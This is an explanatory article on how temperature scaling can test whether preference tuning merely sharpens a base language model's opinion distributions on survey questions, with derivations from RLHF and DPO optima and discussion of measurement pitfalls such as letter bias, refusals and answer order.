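# Temperature scaling when comparing the opinions of base and preference-tuned language models

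## What temperature changes in a distribution of opinions and what it leaves alone

Temperature is a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities a language model gives to its possible outputs. Most people who adjust it want a model's text to be more varied or more predictable. Researchers who study the opinions in model answers also change it to test whether two versions of a model favour different answers or favour the same answers with different strength.

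Developers train a base model only to predict text, mostly from the internet. They turn it into a preference-tuned model by training it further on human or AI judgements of which answers are better, for example through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The familiar chat assistants are trained this way. On opinion questions, a preference-tuned model usually spreads its answers over fewer options than its base model does. This may be because tuning exaggerated leanings the base model already had, or because it gave the model new ones.

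### One survey question

In 2017 the Pew Research Center asked Americans how much the ease of obtaining guns legally contributes to gun violence. The options were "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not too much" and "not at all". About three in ten chose each of the top two answers, according to Pew's *America's Complex Relationship With Guns* (2017). Pew found that 76% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans chose one of those two. Axios' *Where Americans agree and disagree on gun control* (2017), which draws on the same survey, reports that 43% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans chose "a great deal".

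A language model's opinion distribution on a survey question is the set of probabilities it gives to the answer options. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) labelled the options A to D and read off the log-probability of each letter as the model's next token (the unit of text a model produces at each step). They exponentiated the four numbers and divided each result by the total, treating refusals separately. In their example, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 answers a question about guns in the role of a Democrat, with log-probabilities of −0.6, −0.8, −13.4 and −14.8. After normalising, "a great deal" has 55% and "a fair amount" 45%. The two lower options have a combined probability of about two in a million, although nearly a quarter of actual Democrats chose one of them.

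This section uses the word "opinion" for convenience. Santurkar and colleagues do not regard models as having opinions of their own, and *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* (2024) notes that many people interpret a model's probabilities as a measure of its uncertainty. The arithmetic below is the same under either interpretation.

### Concentrated answers

Santurkar and colleagues built the OpinionQA dataset from 1,498 questions in 15 Pew surveys and ran nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs on it. Four were base models, and the other five had gone through some form of training on human feedback, which for some meant imitating human-written answers. The most recent of these five, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 0.99 of its probability on a single option, though people rarely agree to that degree, even within one party.

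To compare a model with a group of people, the study used a score between 0 and 1, where 1 is a perfect match. The score is based on the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, counted as the amount of probability moved times the number of steps it travels along the answer scale. The base model davinci scored 0.781 when compared with Democrats and 0.769 with Republicans, while text-davinci-003 scored 0.718 and 0.679. Narrowing alone would be expected to lower both scores, because a distribution concentrated on one option is far from that of any group whose members disagree. The score fell more for Republicans, which may reflect a change of direction as well.

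Santurkar and colleagues asked whether text-davinci-003's opinions were unlike those of every group, or whether the model was reproducing only the most common view of some group. They used a temperature of 0.001 to sharpen the human distributions until they were as concentrated as the model's, and report that the exact value mattered little. The model's opinions were close to the sharpened distributions for liberals and moderates. They concluded that training on human feedback had skewed the model towards liberals and pushed it close to caricature, with a 99% approval rate for Joe Biden.

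This comparison discards much of the information about how opinions are divided. A temperature of 0.001 raises every probability to the thousandth power, which turns a lead of 30% to 29% into odds of more than a hundred trillion to one. On the gun question, where the top two answers were about equally common among Americans overall, a lead of about one point would give one answer nearly all the probability. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) still uses OpinionQA and represents each group by its majority answer, which has the same effect, and it acknowledges that this method misses differences within the group.

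The 2023 results also do not show what tuning did to any particular base model. OpenAI developed text-davinci-003 from text-davinci-002, which it had based on code-davinci-002, and code-davinci-002 was not among the nine models. Comparing text-davinci-003 with davinci therefore mixes the effect of tuning with other differences. AI21's j1-grande and its instruction-tuned successor are a closer pair, and their scores changed little, from 0.792 to 0.795 against Democrats and from 0.797 to 0.776 against Republicans. Tuning often narrows a model's distribution of opinions strongly, but not always.

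Low variety in tuned models' answers has persisted in models newer than those of 2023. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compares three base models with their tuned versions on 59 Pew questions about the economy. When the models played survey respondents, the tuned version's answers were further from the human distribution in all three pairs, and its wording was 8 to 14 times as repetitive. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports on 100 combinations of an OpinionQA question and an invented respondent, each run 50 times. In 57 of them, the model gave the same answer every time.

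For any pair of base and tuned models, the question is whether tuning sharpened the base model's opinions or changed them. The simplest sharpening hypothesis, uniform sharpening, is that every tuned distribution is the corresponding base distribution raised to the same power and renormalised. There are theoretical reasons to expect preference training to do something like this. The hypothesis is also testable, because a temperature can undo a common power but very little else.

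### The formula

Let p(i) be the probability of option i. At temperature T it becomes

p_T(i) = p(i)^(1/T) / Σ_j p(j)^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all the options and makes the new probabilities add up to one. Dividing every log-probability by T and renormalising gives the same result. At T = 1 nothing changes. Above 1 the distribution flattens, towards equal shares for all options as T grows without limit. Below 1 it sharpens, and near zero the leading option takes everything.

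Most of what follows comes from comparing two options. In the ratio of p_T(i) to p_T(j) the sum cancels, which leaves

log [p_T(i) / p_T(j)] = (1/T) × log [p(i) / p(j)]

Temperature divides the log-odds of every pair of options (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) by the same positive number. This doesn't change the sign of the log-odds, so the more probable of two options stays more probable at every temperature, and equally probable options stay equally probable. If the log-odds of A over B were twice those of B over C, they remain twice as large. An option with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero.

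Suppose a base model gives options A, B and C the probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Cubing them gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing by their sum, 0.16, gives (0.78, 0.17, 0.05). This is the base distribution at a temperature of one third. The log-odds of A over B have tripled, from 0.51 to 1.53. If the tuned model's distribution is the cubed one, a temperature of 3 takes the cube root of each probability and rescales them to sum to 1, which returns (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), apart from rounding.

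Suppose instead that tuning produced (0.17, 0.78, 0.05). This distribution is exactly as concentrated as the cubed one, but a temperature of 3 turns it into (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). B is still the most likely option, and no other temperature will change that. Temperature can also fail to recover the base distribution when tuning leaves the order unchanged. For example, a temperature of 3 turns (0.78, 0.12, 0.10) into (0.49, 0.26, 0.25), which leaves almost no gap between B and C. The log-odds of A over B are ten times those of B over C, compared with 1.3 times in the base model, and temperature cannot change that ratio. An unchanged order is therefore necessary but not sufficient for uniform sharpening.

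Very small probabilities grow slowly as the temperature rises. In the gun example, text-davinci-003's log-odds of "a great deal" over "not too much" were 12.8. A temperature of 3 reduces them to 4.3, which raises the probability of "not too much" from about one in a million to 0.7%. The two lower options together don't reach a quarter of the probability, roughly their share among Democrats, until the temperature is about 12.

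The formula is exact when the temperature acts on the option probabilities themselves. Sampling temperature acts on each token in turn, so the formula fits longer answers less closely. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model had to name the single best album. As expected, the same album, *The Dark Side of the Moon*, led at every setting, with 90% of the answers at a temperature of 0.8, 88% at 1.3 and 82% at 2.0. One other album took the rest. If the formula had applied to whole answers, the leader's share would have fallen further, to about 79% at 1.3 and 71% at 2.0. Chance variation in the samples may account for part of the gap.

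### Spread

Entropy is the usual measure of how spread out a distribution is. It is the sum of −p(i) × log p(i) over the options, in bits if the logarithm is to base 2. It is zero when one option has all the probability and largest when all the options are equal. The entropy of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) is 1.49 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three options, and the entropy of the cubed version is 0.93 bits.

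Raising the temperature raises entropy unless all the options with nonzero probability are equally likely. To see why, write b for 1/T and measure entropy in natural logarithms. The derivative of entropy with respect to b is then −b times the variance of log p(i) under the distribution at that temperature. This variance is positive except in the equally likely case, so entropy falls as b grows and rises as T grows. In the album experiment, entropy rose from 0.47 to 0.53 to 0.68 bits.

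Entropy can also reveal a kind of narrowing that variance can miss. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, a 2026 calibration study, ran a six-item questionnaire with five options per item. When the models were given no description of a respondent to imitate, they chose the midpoint for 60% of their answers and one of the two end options for the rest. The variance was comparable to that in the other conditions because answers at the extremes add heavily to it, but the entropy was 1.24 bits, compared with 2.20 for real respondents.

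Entropy does not depend on which option holds the probability. The distributions (0.78, 0.17, 0.05) and (0.17, 0.78, 0.05) have the same entropy but favour different answers. Matching a tuned model's entropy to its base model's therefore cannot show that their opinions agree.

### Averages

Many opinion questions have ordered answers, and researchers often number the options and report the mean. Temperature can change this mean even though it preserves the order of the probabilities. For example, a base model might assign the probabilities (0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30) to the answers on a five-point scale from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree".

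| Temperature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 3.18 | 2.31 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 3.50 | 2.23 |
| 1/3 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 4.17 | 1.78 |

Cubing the distribution moves the mean from 3.5 to 4.17, towards strong agreement, but leaves the ranking of the five options unchanged. A researcher who saw only the two means could easily report that tuning had made the model agree more with the statement, even though tuning had not changed which of any two answers the model preferred.

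Temperature scaling can even move the mean across the midpoint. If the base model is divided, with probabilities (0.34, 0.04, 0.06, 0.28, 0.28), its mean is 3.12, slightly on the side of agreement. When the distribution is cubed, the mean falls to 2.85, slightly on the side of disagreement, because "strongly disagree" was the largest single answer and sharpening increases its share. Totals over several options can also change order. The two agreeing options together fall from 56% to 43% when the distribution is raised to the fifth power. Temperature scaling is guaranteed to preserve the order of single options, but not of pollsters' combined figures, such as "a great deal or a fair amount".

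In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) had models answer World Values Survey questions as people from ten countries and territories, then compared the predicted averages with the real ones. They note that a higher temperature tends to pull the expected response towards the centre of the scale, while a lower one concentrates probability on the most common answer. Lowering the temperature below 1 increased the error in the averages under every prompting method they tried, which shows that the effect is large enough to matter on real survey questions. The study did not compare base models with their tuned versions, so it does not show how much of any shift between the two is due to sharpening.

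A distribution that is symmetrical about the midpoint keeps its mean at every temperature, and *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) found models with the same average opinion and different entropy. But most answer distributions lean one way, and for those a change in the scale score does not prove that preferences changed. The Wasserstein distance also depends on where the probability sits along the scale, so in the 2023 scores comparing models with Democrats and Republicans, sharpening alone can bring a model closer to one party than to the other.

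Abels and colleagues corrected for the shift in the mean. Their adjusted probabilities are proportional to p(i)^(1/T) × exp(βr_i), where r_i is the number of option i on the scale, and they choose β to keep the mean fixed. This lets them give simulated respondents a realistic spread without disturbing a good estimate of the average. A test for uniform sharpening, however, has to use plain temperature and let the mean move, because the correction adds β(r_i − r_j) to the log-odds of each pair of options, which favours one end of the scale and can change the order of the options. For example, sharpening the divided distribution above while holding its mean at 3.12 would move option 5 ahead of option 4, with which it had been level.

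## Why preference training might act like a lower temperature

In RLHF, human raters compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices by scoring each response. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, and penalise it for moving away from a reference model, usually a copy of the language model from before this stage. The weight of the penalty, β, strongly affects how narrow the model's answers become.

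### The best trade-off between reward and penalty

Suppose for now that the reference model is the base model. For one prompt, let p(y) be the base model's probability for response y, q(y) the tuned model's, and r(y) the reward. Training tries to maximise

Σ_y q(y) r(y) − β × KL(q‖p)

The second term contains the KL divergence, Σ_y q(y) log [q(y)/p(y)], which measures how poorly the base distribution p approximates the tuned distribution q. It is zero when the two are equal.

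Without the penalty, a model maximizes its reward by giving the highest-scoring response every time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two responses that split the raters 51% to 49%. A model trained on reward alone would always produce the one that 51% preferred. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because the objective doesn't reward variety.

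With the penalty, the optimum is

q*(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. This follows from rearranging the objective into β log Z − β × KL(q‖q*). The first part doesn't depend on q, and the second is largest, at zero, when q equals q*. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the raters' comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same optimum.

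For two answers i and j, the formula becomes

log [q*(i)/q*(j)] = log [p(i)/p(j)] + [r(i) − r(j)]/β

The reward adds a term to the base model's log-odds, whereas temperature multiplies them. If all answers earn the same reward, the distribution doesn't change, so the KL penalty doesn't sharpen it by itself.

Adding a reward term to the log-odds can have the same effect as multiplying them if the reward rises in proportion to the base model's log-probabilities. In the earlier example, the base model gives options A, B and C the probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). A reward of 2β × log p(y) triples all the log-odds and produces the same cubed distribution, (0.78, 0.17, 0.05).

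But a reward can also favour a particular answer. A bonus of 2β for B alone gives (0.17, 0.76, 0.07), which is almost as concentrated but makes B the most likely answer. Giving the bonus to A instead produces (0.88, 0.07, 0.05). This keeps the base model's order but isn't uniform sharpening, because B is still one and a half times as likely as C. In an extreme case from OpenAI's early experiments, researchers trained a model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment, and its completions ended up describing a wedding party whatever the prompt.

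### A reward for familiar text

Why would a reward repeat the base model's preferences? Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters have a typicality bias: they favour text that is familiar and easy to process. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure and to judge easily processed statements as more truthful. A base model learns from an enormous amount of text, so the probability it gives to a response is a rough measure of how typical that response is. Zhang and colleagues therefore write the reward as

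r(y) = u(y) + α log p(y) + ε

where u(y) is the true usefulness of the response, α is the strength of the bias, and ε is noise that is the same for every response to a given prompt. Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

q*(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(u(y)/β)

The bias contributes a factor of p(y)^(α/β), which combines with the existing p(y) to give p(y)^(1 + α/β), and ε cancels when the probabilities are renormalised. If α is positive, the exponent is greater than 1. Among equally useful responses, the factor that depends on usefulness is constant, so their probabilities are proportional to their base probabilities raised to this power. This sharpens the distribution over those responses uniformly and favours the more typical ones.

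Survey questions about opinions usually have no correct answer, but raters may still find an answer more useful because they agree with it, and a developer's instructions to raters may favour caution or neutrality. Usefulness then differs between the options, so the last factor matters.

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt that were rated equally correct, and used the difference in log-probability under the base model to predict which response was rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. A response one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful.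 When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates of α fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

These results are good evidence that helpfulness ratings and typicality are correlated, but weaker evidence of a bias, because two equally correct responses can differ in clarity, and the clearer one may be both more probable and more useful. Zhang and colleagues also checked four other preference datasets with five smaller base models, and found that the preferred response was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. They did not control for correctness in that check, and GPT-4 made the judgements in one of the datasets.

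Putting these values of α into the exponent would give implausibly low temperatures. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives typical values of β as 0.01 to 0.1. With α at 0.57, the exponent would be between 6.7 and 58, which would leave almost no variety in any answer.

The calculation is wrong because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, but Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token. For responses of 100 tokens, the average is a hundredth of the total, so the α for the total is 0.0057 and the exponent is between 1.06 and 1.57. When the two responses in a pair differ in length, no single conversion exists. For a one-token answer, the average and total are equal, but using the estimate there assumes that raters' taste in long responses also applies to single-letter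 answers.

The scale of the rewards is another obstacle, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A value of β therefore means little without the scale of the reward model used with it. The HelpSteer estimates support a positive α, and so an exponent above 1, but the size of the exponent has to be estimated by comparing the base and tuned models directly.

### Slope and remainder

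Taking the log-odds of two options in Zhang and colleagues' formula gives the equation behind most tests of uniform sharpening:

tuned log-odds = slope × base log-odds + remainder

The slope is 1 + α/β and the remainder is [u(i) − u(j)]/β. Uniform sharpening means the remainder is zero for every pair of options and the slope is the same for every question. Since neither α nor β depends on the question in this theory, a single temperature, equal to the slope, should work for the whole model.

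When the remainder isn't zero, the same temperature shrinks it without removing it. Suppose tuning cubes the probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and also adds 2 to the log-odds of B over each of the others. The tuned distribution is (0.38, 0.60, 0.02). A temperature of 3 turns this into (0.39, 0.45, 0.16). This undoes the cubing but leaves a third of the remainder, so B still leads.

A researcher can't determine the slope from a single pair of options. If the log-odds are 0.5 in the base model and 1.5 in the tuned one, the slope might be 3 with no remainder, or 1 with a remainder of 1. The researcher can tell these two cases apart only by requiring the same slope across many options and questions.

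Even then, the slope describes the shape of the change but does not identify its cause. Typicality bias would produce a slope above 1, but so could a sincere judgement by raters that the more common opinions are more useful. In that case, u(y) would rise with log p(y), and a fit would count that part of their judgement as slope.

### Majority opinions

A tuned model can become one-sided even without typicality bias. Xiao and colleagues show that when β is 1, the tuned model's probability of choosing each of two responses is proportional to the base model's probability of choosing it times the share of raters who prefer it. Suppose 70% of raters prefer apples to oranges, and the base model chooses apples 80% of the time. The products are 0.56 for apples and 0.06 for oranges, so the tuned model chooses apples 90% of the time. If the base model instead chooses oranges 80% of the time, the tuned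 model chooses apples only 37% of the time, even though most raters prefer them.

In both cases the slope is exactly 1, and the remainder is the raters' own log-odds. The distribution narrows when the raters and the base model agree, because their log-odds add. In the extreme form, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the base model gives one of the two responses almost no probability, so the raters' views hardly matter. This can happen even when the reward model represents the raters perfectly.

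They found that in Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference model's preference between two complete responses was usually close to 0% or 100%, while the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread. They suspect that differences in length were partly responsible, since each additional token lowers a response's probability. Length would matter much less for single-letter survey answers.

Slocum and colleagues emphasise the size of β instead. In their analysis, optimal tuning multiplies the base probability of a response by the share of raters who prefer it, with that share raised to the power 1/β. With β at 0.1, a majority of 80% to 20% multiplies the odds of the majority's answer by about a million. A base model that was evenly divided would give that answer 99.9999% of the time after tuning, and one that gave it only 1% of the time would give it 99.99% of the time.

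This also sharpens opinions, but they are the raters' rather than the base model's. In the evenly divided case, raising the temperature to 10 would return the raters' split of 80% to 20%. A researcher who saw a plausible spread of opinion reappear at a high temperature could easily mistake it for the base model's original distribution.

Such large log-odds may also explain why many users have the impression that temperature has no effect on tuned models. An online page titled *mode collapse* claims that these models have the same distribution at all temperatures. The temperature formula rules this out except in special cases, such as an exact tie, but the difference would be hard to notice over the range that people normally use, because odds of a million to one are still about a thousand to one at a temperature of 2.

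Slocum and colleagues propose Soft Preference Learning to preserve more variety. The KL penalty rewards the tuned model both for high entropy and for giving responses that are probable under the base model. Their method gives the entropy part a separate weight, here called λ, and keeps β for the other part. The new optimum is the ordinary DPO optimum raised to the power β/λ, so λ/β acts as a temperature on whole responses.

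Doubling λ from its standard value of β halves both the slope and the remainder. The result is a milder version of the tuned model that still reflects the raters' influence. Raising the temperature after training has the same effect on the probabilities of single-letter answers. It recovers the base model only if the remainder was already zero.

### Tempered and tilted distributions

Researchers who study reasoning similarly disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new skills or only sharpens what it already does. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) compares two training targets. A tempered distribution is the base distribution raised to a power. A tilted distribution multiplies this by exp(r/β), where r is a reward for completing the task. In the terms used above, tempering changes only the slope, while tilting adds a remainder.

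Mathematics suits this comparison because the reward can be whether the final answer is correct. On the easier problem sets, sampling methods that sharpen the distribution improved the accuracy of two models of about 3 billion parameters, sometimes almost as much as training on correctness did. On harder competition problems, with a stronger model, the same methods did worse than ordinary sampling, while training on correctness still helped. Sharpening through training was unstable. When Mittal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to produce the text most probable under the original model, accuracy on one benchmark fell from 63.5% at an early checkpoint to 19.6% at the end, whereas training on correctness finished at 66.9%.

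So sharpening does not explain everything reward training does in mathematics. Opinion questions may be different, because a right answer to an equation is clearly more useful than a wrong one, while two opinions may differ little in usefulness. The experiments also started from instruction-tuned models, so they don't compare a base model with its first tuned version.

Mittal and colleagues traced part of the instability to the fact that the most probable responses tend to be short. This matters when a model expresses opinions in sentences, because tempering then acts on each wording separately. Suppose a base model supports a policy with one stock phrase, which has a probability of 0.4, and opposes it with three different phrases, each with a probability of 0.2, so opposition leads by 60% to 40%. Cubing the four probabilities and renormalising raises support to 73%, which reverses the ranking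 of the opinions even though the ranking of the phrases stays the same.

Lowering the temperature at each token is not equivalent to lowering it over whole responses, as both Mittal and colleagues and Slocum and colleagues stress, and it can even change which of two phrases is more likely. Raising the per-token temperature can also damage the text. When Slocum and colleagues generated stories, a DPO model at a temperature of 1.4 began producing non-words, while their method at an equivalent whole-response temperature of 2 produced mostly readable stories. Slocum and colleagues consider ordinary temperature effective for the next token on multiple-choice questions, which is one reason to test uniform sharpening on lettered answers.

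### What real training does differently

The derivation assumed that the reference model is the base model. In practice, developers usually do supervised fine-tuning first, training the model to imitate examples of good responses, and then use the fine-tuned model as the reference. Supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards the distribution of its examples, and the result need not be a power of the base distribution. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues find that this stage often narrows the range of meanings in a model's output, because the examples are less varied than the pretraining text, and that the problem gets worse as models get larger.

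Zhang and colleagues use the same symbol for the model that measures typicality and for the reference model. If typicality depends on the base model but the penalty refers to the fine-tuned one, the equation becomes

tuned log-odds = (1 + α/β) × base log-odds + change from supervised fine-tuning + [u(i) − u(j)]/β

The remainder includes any change that supervised fine-tuning made to the log-odds, unless that change was proportional to the base log-odds. A large remainder could therefore come from the example responses rather than the raters' preferences.

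People can easily confuse the two stages, as they did with text-davinci-002. In an early forum discussion of why this model's answers were so uniform, many participants assumed that OpenAI had used RLHF. It later emerged that the company had used supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that raters had given top marks. One commenter in the discussion suggested that much of fine-tuning consists of learning to give the answer the model would give at a temperature of zero. The commenter thought the results would look similar if fine-tuning mainly scaled up all the logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities), which is what a lower temperature does, but added that fine-tuning obviously does something slightly more sophisticated, because it avoids some of the faults that models show at a temperature of zero.

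The same commenter described a change that no temperature scaling could produce. If a base model answers "yes" to a question 80% of the time, the ideal assistant would say "probably" every time. The commenter expected the actual model to say "yes" every time, since it wasn't capable enough to do better. If so, uniform sharpening might fit a more capable model's answers less well, because that model would have learned to express its uncertainty in words.

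Training may also stop well before the optimum. Xiao and colleagues describe early stopping as a partial remedy for the bias that the KL penalty carries over from the reference model. Korbak and colleagues say the optimum may be a distribution that the model cannot represent. Some developers leave out the KL penalty entirely, which Mittal and colleagues report is common for tasks with checkable answers. β is then zero, so the formula no longer applies, and the base model's preferences remain only because training started from them and did not erase them.

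Finally, raters compare responses to the kinds of requests that assistants receive, and few of those look like a survey question with four lettered options. Any sharpening has to generalise from these requests to survey questions, and it may not do so evenly. The forum post *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* disputes that RLHF is especially to blame for narrow outputs. It includes prompts for random numbers written as a Python session or a shell command, which look nothing like a chat with an assistant, and invites readers to find narrowing on prompts of this kind. If the amount of narrowing depends on the format of the prompt, so does the slope, and a temperature that fits one set of questions may not fit another.

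## Obtaining two answer distributions that can be compared

A test of uniform sharpening compares the log-odds of the same options in two models. If researchers obtain the log-odds differently for each model, the difference in method affects the slope or the remainder and looks like an effect of tuning. Features of multiple-choice prompts also distort both sets of log-odds, even when the procedure is the same.

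### Options and the answer position

The standard procedure is to read the next-token probabilities of the option letters, as Santurkar and colleagues did for OpinionQA. The prompt often ends with "Answer:".

Both models should see the same options in the same words. The number of options matters too. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026), a study of how option count affects a model's decisions, cites an experiment in which every model used less of the rating scale as it was refined from 2 points to 14. A temperature fitted to four-point questions may therefore not suit ten-point ones.

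A base model and a chat model may use different tokens for the same answer letter. Many models have one token for "A" and another for "A" with a space before it. After "Answer:", a base model will usually produce the token with the space, while a chat model starting a reply will usually produce the one without it. A researcher who reads the probability of the same token from both models can miss nearly all of the probability that one of them gives to the letter.

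### Probability outside the options

A tuned model may not start its reply with an answer letter. Suppose it gives 90% of its probability to "I", the first word of a refusal, 4% to "Sure", 5% to A and 1% to B. Renormalising over A and B gives them 83% and 17%, which looks like a clear opinion even though the two letters together had only 6% of the original probability.

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave six tuned models 414 OpinionQA questions about public issues and compared each model's most likely letter with the answer in its full reply. The two differed in 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13.3% for the largest. The smallest model also refused to answer up to 51.4% of the time. Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch for most of them but did not eliminate it. These models date from 2023 and early 2024, and newer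 ones may have very different rates, so researchers need to check each model they use.

Researchers can check this by recording the total probability of the answer letters for every question and both models. A low total means the renormalised distribution describes a reply the model would rarely give. Researchers can then leave refusals out and report how common they are, as Santurkar and colleagues did, or count refusal as another option, as Wang and colleagues did. The first approach compares the opinions the models express when they answer. The second also captures whether tuning taught the model to refuse. If it did, the difference left after temperature scaling will be large, because the base model gives refusal little probability and no temperature can move an option from last place to first.

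Sampling at a high temperature makes the missing probability worse. Suppose two options have 70% and 29%, and 100,000 other tokens share the last 1% equally. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of every probability before renormalising. The square roots are 0.84 and 0.54 for the options and 0.0003 for each other token, which adds up to 32 across the other tokens. The model would then choose one of the two options about 4% of the time. Real models don't spread their leftover probability so evenly, but the example shows why text sampled at a high temperature can become incoherent even though the ratio between the options still follows the formula exactly. Applying the temperature to the recorded log-probabilities of the options gives the same ratio without any sampling.

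### Option order and labels

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) asked 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a demographic survey by the US Census Bureau. They shuffled which answer appeared beside which letter, so an unbiased model would choose every letter equally often. The models showed a substantial bias towards A. The bias was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, which tended to choose the same letter for every question.

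In a separate experiment on several families of base models, they shuffled the letters and the positions independently. Most questions showed both letter bias and position bias, and letter bias was more common. They suspected that models favoured A because it so often starts an English sentence. When they replaced B with I, which starts sentences even more often, small models favoured I. Using letters such as R, S and N reduced letter bias somewhat but increased position bias, so relabelling the options doesn't solve the problem.

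When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged each model's answers over the possible orders of the choices, the base models' answers were close to uniform, regardless of the question or model size. Tuned models' answers varied more in entropy from question to question. The results were much the same on the Pew and World Values Survey questions that earlier studies of opinions had used. Near-uniform base answers make a temperature fit less informative, because small errors in log-odds close to zero change the slope a great deal, and almost any model will resemble a near-uniform target if its temperature is raised enough.

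Later studies still find these biases, though their size varies:

- *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the response scale for half its survey samples. After converting the answers back, the average answer differed by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model was small, with about 3.5 billion parameters, and it favoured options near the end of the list.
- *RBCorr* (2026) tested open models on ten question-answering datasets and found a moderate bias towards "No" on yes-or-no questions. Larger models and instruction-tuned versions usually spread their choices more evenly over the labels.
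- *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found mostly small order effects in recent commercial models. The exception was gpt-5-mini, where order shifted answers to yes-or-no questions by up to 23.3 percentage points.

The *RBCorr* result matters most here because it suggests that tuning can change the bias itself, although Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found A-bias of similar strength in base and tuned models. In either case, a fit that uses only one answer order may largely measure the effect of tuning on the model's bias toward the letter A.

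The remedy is to average over orders. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) gives a procedure for two options, which is to run the question with each assignment of letters to answers, convert the letter probabilities back to answer probabilities, and then pool them. It also keeps the results for each assignment so that readers can see how large the label effect was.

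Four options have 24 possible orders, but four rotations of the list are enough to pair every option with every letter once. Using only the original list and its reverse takes two prompts instead of four and keeps a scale such as "a great deal" to "not at all" in sequence. However, the two middle options then never appear beside A, so a bias towards A makes the ends of the scale look more popular than they are.

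Researchers also have to decide what to average across the two answer orders. Suppose a base model's log-odds favour X over Y by 0.5 because of the answers' content, and favour whichever answer is labelled A by 2. If tuning triples all the log-odds, the tuned model is a uniformly sharpened copy of the base model in both orders.

| | X labelled A | X labelled B | Average log-odds | Log-odds of the averaged probabilities |
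|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| Tuned | 7.5 | −4.5 | 1.5 | 0.02 |

Averaging the log-odds cancels the bias and gives the correct slope of 3. Averaging the probabilities instead makes it look as if tuning flattened the model's opinions, because the tuned model chooses A almost every time and so appears evenly divided between X and Y. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged probabilities, which would push any model with a strong A-bias towards uniform answers. But this can't fully explain their result, because the larger base models were often near uniform before any averaging.

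Averaging log-probabilities cancels a bias only if the bias adds the same amount to a letter's log-probability regardless of which answer the letter labels. Real biases don't meet this condition exactly. *Rigel-Ladon* describes AnyJev, a method that averages log-probabilities over rotations and also corrects for the model's general preference among labels. On two tasks with 20 options, it reduced the share of answers that changed with the order of the options from 0.33 to 0.14 on one task and 0.18 on the other, but each question took 20 runs instead of one.

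### Wording and prompt format

The rest of the prompt can affect the answers just as strongly. When Wang and colleagues used an instruction that included a sample question with the answer "C", C was Llama-2-70b-Chat's most likely letter about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the instruction only asked it to start with a letter. Changing the sample answer to "A/B/C" shifted the choices towards A and B. Example answers are common in tests of knowledge, but they are therefore a poor way to show a model how to format its answer to an opinion question.

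Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated their experiments with eight other prompts, including interview and chat styles, and their overall findings held. This suggests that averages over many questions don't depend much on the prompt, but the fitted temperature may still vary. Fitting it separately for each wording shows how much it changes.

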